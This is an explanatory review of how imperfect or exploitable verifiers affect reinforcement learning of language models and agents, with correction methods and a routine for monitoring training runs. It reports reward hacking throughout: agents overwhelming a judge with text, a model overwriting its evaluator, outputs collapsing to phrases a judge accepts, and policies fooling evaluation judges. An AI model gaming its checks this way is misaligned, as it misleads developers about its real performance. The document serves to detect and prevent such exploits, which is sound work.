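Two papers seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and flipped test results at random. With up to 20% of results flipped, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without flipping. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on wrong reference answers. It ended 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct ones.

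Gupta and Joshi explain the difference by the type of error, and the details of the experiments mostly support them. Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts of all attempts in a group together, and drew new flips each time a problem came up. A full flip turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so with flip probability $f$ the expected advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A.$$

At a 20% flip rate, the signal is weaker but still favors correct programs, and a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time. Flipping a whole group of eight failures also gives eight identical rewards, which produce no update. Flipping single attempts can create a lone wrong verdict, which GRPO weights heavily. Consistent with this, flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, a larger drop than flipping 10% of whole groups caused.

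In Zhu and Kang's experiments, each wrong reference came from a mistake the model itself had made and stayed the same throughout training, so the errors never averaged out. Because the mistakes were the model's own, these rewards were easy for it to get, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct references. Zhu and Kang also found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers in a dataset used by some earlier work were right, which explained why that work had reported good results from supposedly all-wrong answers.

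The papers' findings differ partly because they studied different amounts of error, as well as different types. With 10% wrong references, Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points on average. At 20% noise, Plesner and colleagues' interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The results are compatible at these rates, and the word "destructive" is based mainly on runs in which at least half the references were wrong.

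Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower when trained on the original versions than when trained on the corrected ones. The models could run a query, see the result and revise the query, which is closer to an agent's work than solving a mathematics problem is.

Plesner and colleagues also found reason for caution when they replaced the unit tests with a small language model that guessed whether each test would pass. The score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from this judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 87.1%. They ran each judge only once, but they say that their random flips don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

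### Weak tests that did little harm

Training with persistent false positives doesn't always plateau or collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared training runs that differed only in their tests. Some used the original tests for 250 Python problems, about three per problem, and the others used an extended set with about 100 per problem. Zhang published the main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, and scored the resulting models on new problems with the extended tests.

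The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, the model trained on them scored 0.20 points lower than the other model, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The inflated reward was therefore a misleading measure of progress but did no detectable damage to the model. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Most of the others were disputable because the extended tests were questionable or checked for something the problem didn't clearly specify.

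The wrong programs don't seem to have shared a trick. The untrained model already wrote many of the same faulty programs, and false positives didn't become more common during training. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. The policy can't reuse a missing test case from one problem on the next, as it can reuse "Certainly" on any problem. Two other small models gave similar results, but the training lasted only 400 steps, so a larger model or one trained for longer could still learn an exploit.

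### How far this carries over to agents

Froger and colleagues trained an agent using an early version of the verifier from Gaia2, the simulated smartphone benchmark, as the reward. The agent learned to write text that overwhelmed the verifier's language model, which then accepted work it should have rejected. The researchers fixed this by adding a check on the style of the agent's text.

That language model decided only one part of the verdict. A model that decided all of it would have given the agent more to exploit. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform that Gaia2 runs on, reports that a model given all the agent's actions and all the criteria tended to accept episodes too readily, and only 53% of the episodes it passed should have passed. Its $J$ was still about 0.5, so it could have worked as a reward if its errors had been random.

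In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist", which is wrong if taken literally. Froger and colleagues had already described their training run, and OpenWebRL and VeriCUA each trained agents with different judges and compared the results. Zhu and Kang's database experiment also involved several rounds of action and feedback.

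The survey is right about a narrower point. None of these projects planted a known error in a database, file or URL check, trained an agent on it, and measured the true success rate with a perfect check. The research on agents therefore shows that the choice of check matters and that agents can exploit a flaw, but doesn't show how much harm a given error does. The best available predictions come from mathematics and code:

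| Error in an agent's check | Can the policy trigger or avoid it? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts fail at random | No | Slower learning |
| Exact match rejects full sentences | It can avoid the error by giving short answers | A delay, then normal learning by an agent that has become terse |
| The reference for one task is wrong | It can pass only by repeating that mistake | Wasted or harmful practice on that task |
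| A substring check accepts a copied page | Yes, on every task with this check | A plateau, with an agent that finds the right page and copies all of it |
| A crash in the check counts as a pass | Yes, if the agent's output can cause the crash | Collapse |

The numbers probably don't carry over to agents. Web benchmarks often apply the same few matching functions to hundreds of tasks, so a flaw in one function can affect many of them, which makes it more like the "Certainly" rule than Zhang's missing test cases. Agents also act on the machine that produces the evidence for the check. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which the model could overwrite its evaluator. One small model ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems on its first try. This happened most readily when honest success was rare, as it often is for agents on long tasks. Preventing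 agents from modifying the evaluator stops this exploit but doesn't fix flaws in the matching functions.

Many agent projects begin with imitation learning, which adds another risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of six models that first learned from recorded solutions. Only 1.2% of those solutions contained reward hacking, but two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success collapsed. Developers should therefore grade demonstrations with the strictest check they have, even if it is too slow to use as the reward.

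### Correcting the updates

If the error rates are known, one can try to correct the reward. Replacing $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r-\alpha}{J}$$

makes the average reward 1 for successes and 0 for failures, just as the formula for scores recovers the true success rate. In GRPO this has no effect if the program applies it before comparing the attempts, because subtracting the group's average removes $\alpha$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $J$. The published methods therefore apply their corrections after that step. This version, called a backward correction, also makes the updates erratic when $J$ is small.

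A forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in an experiment where researchers had deliberately added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. The gains from such corrections were smaller with real verifiers, at 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 points in another.

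These methods use average error rates, so they can't identify which passes were wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for their wrong references, but it didn't consistently beat ordinary GRPO. On the database task, models trained with it performed 5.1 to 16.3% worse than those trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction on false positives that a policy can exploit, the most dangerous kind.

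Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect grader for some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" rule, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect grader on every second step to prevent it. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. An agent trained this way might find the right answer and still paste a whole page around it. If a developer later went back to using only the faulty check, they would be rewarding that habit again.

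For an agent, a grader good enough for this role is usually a human reviewer or a slow, expensive judge, and few projects could afford to use one on half of all steps. Using one for monitoring is more practical.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can look for faulty checks before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well which problems would give wrong rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). An agent developer could do the same with a few episodes per task and a stricter grader, then repair the worst checks first. For model judges, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known tricks a policy will exploit when trained against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

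Once training starts, the developer needs a second grader that never supplies the reward. It should be stricter than the first and different in kind, such as a database query alongside a model judge, because two similar graders may share a weakness. The routine could look like this:

1. Set aside about 300 tasks. Every 25 steps or so, run the current policy on them and grade the episodes with both graders.
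2. Plot the two scores together. A gap that stays constant may only reflect known errors, but a growing gap needs an explanation.
3. At the start and end of training, have people label a random sample of the policy's own passes and failures, and estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from each sample.
4. After any sudden jump in reward, read some of the new passes before continuing.

The size and spacing in step 1 come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained to answer medical and science questions. With 300 episodes, a gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.4 points if all the disagreements are passes that the second grader rejects. This is precise enough to detect a large exploit but not a slow drift of a point or two.

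Their results show why the second score is necessary. They used one judge for the reward and a panel of three stronger models for monitoring. At each checkpoint, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge all three panel models rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's own reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it never indicated that training should stop. On a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

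An exploit can also appear late in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a run whose reward came from a small trained verifier that had been accurate in advance tests. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions. Its scores agreed with the verifier's for about 450 steps, but then the two diverged and true performance fell steeply. A comparison limited to the first few hundred steps would have missed this.

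Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, as in step 3. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 30% throughout training, but the false positive rate rises from 2% to 20%. With a false negative rate of 15%, the training reward rises from 26.9% to 39.5%, entirely because of the additional false positives. Correcting the final score with the error rates from the start would put the true success rate at about 45% instead of 30%.

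Reading episodes works well for step 4 because exploits tend to be repetitive. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the model's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, half of the runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. An agent's exploit may be harder to spot among dozens of clicks, so it helps to look for episodes that have become much shorter or more alike.

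A reasonable rule is to stop training when the reward rises while the second grader's score stays flat or falls at two checkpoints in a row, or as soon as a reader finds the same false success in several tasks. The threshold is a judgment call, and no study has tested one for agents. If the reward and the second grader's score fall together, the cause may be a broken website or an unstable update.

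The second grader can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with their stronger training judge, judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria barely covered accuracy or concision. Similarly, two graders checking an agent's work could both confirm the order and ignore a deleted address. The people who label the samples should therefore work from the user's instruction, without the list of conditions.

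After stopping, the developer has to repair the check. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes a repair cycle that first moves the verifier to a separate sandbox, which receives only the expected output files. Each later patch has to pass a review, accept saved outputs known to be legitimate, and leave the task solvable in a fresh blind attempt. The system then attacks the patched verifier again.

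The developer should resume training from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, since Egashira and colleagues' policies usually kept their triggers even with help from a perfect grader. The developer should also remove the affected episodes from any data saved for imitation, and regrade the earlier checkpoints with the repaired check. Without regrading, the reward curve will drop at the repair, and nobody will be able to tell how much of the earlier rise was real improvement.
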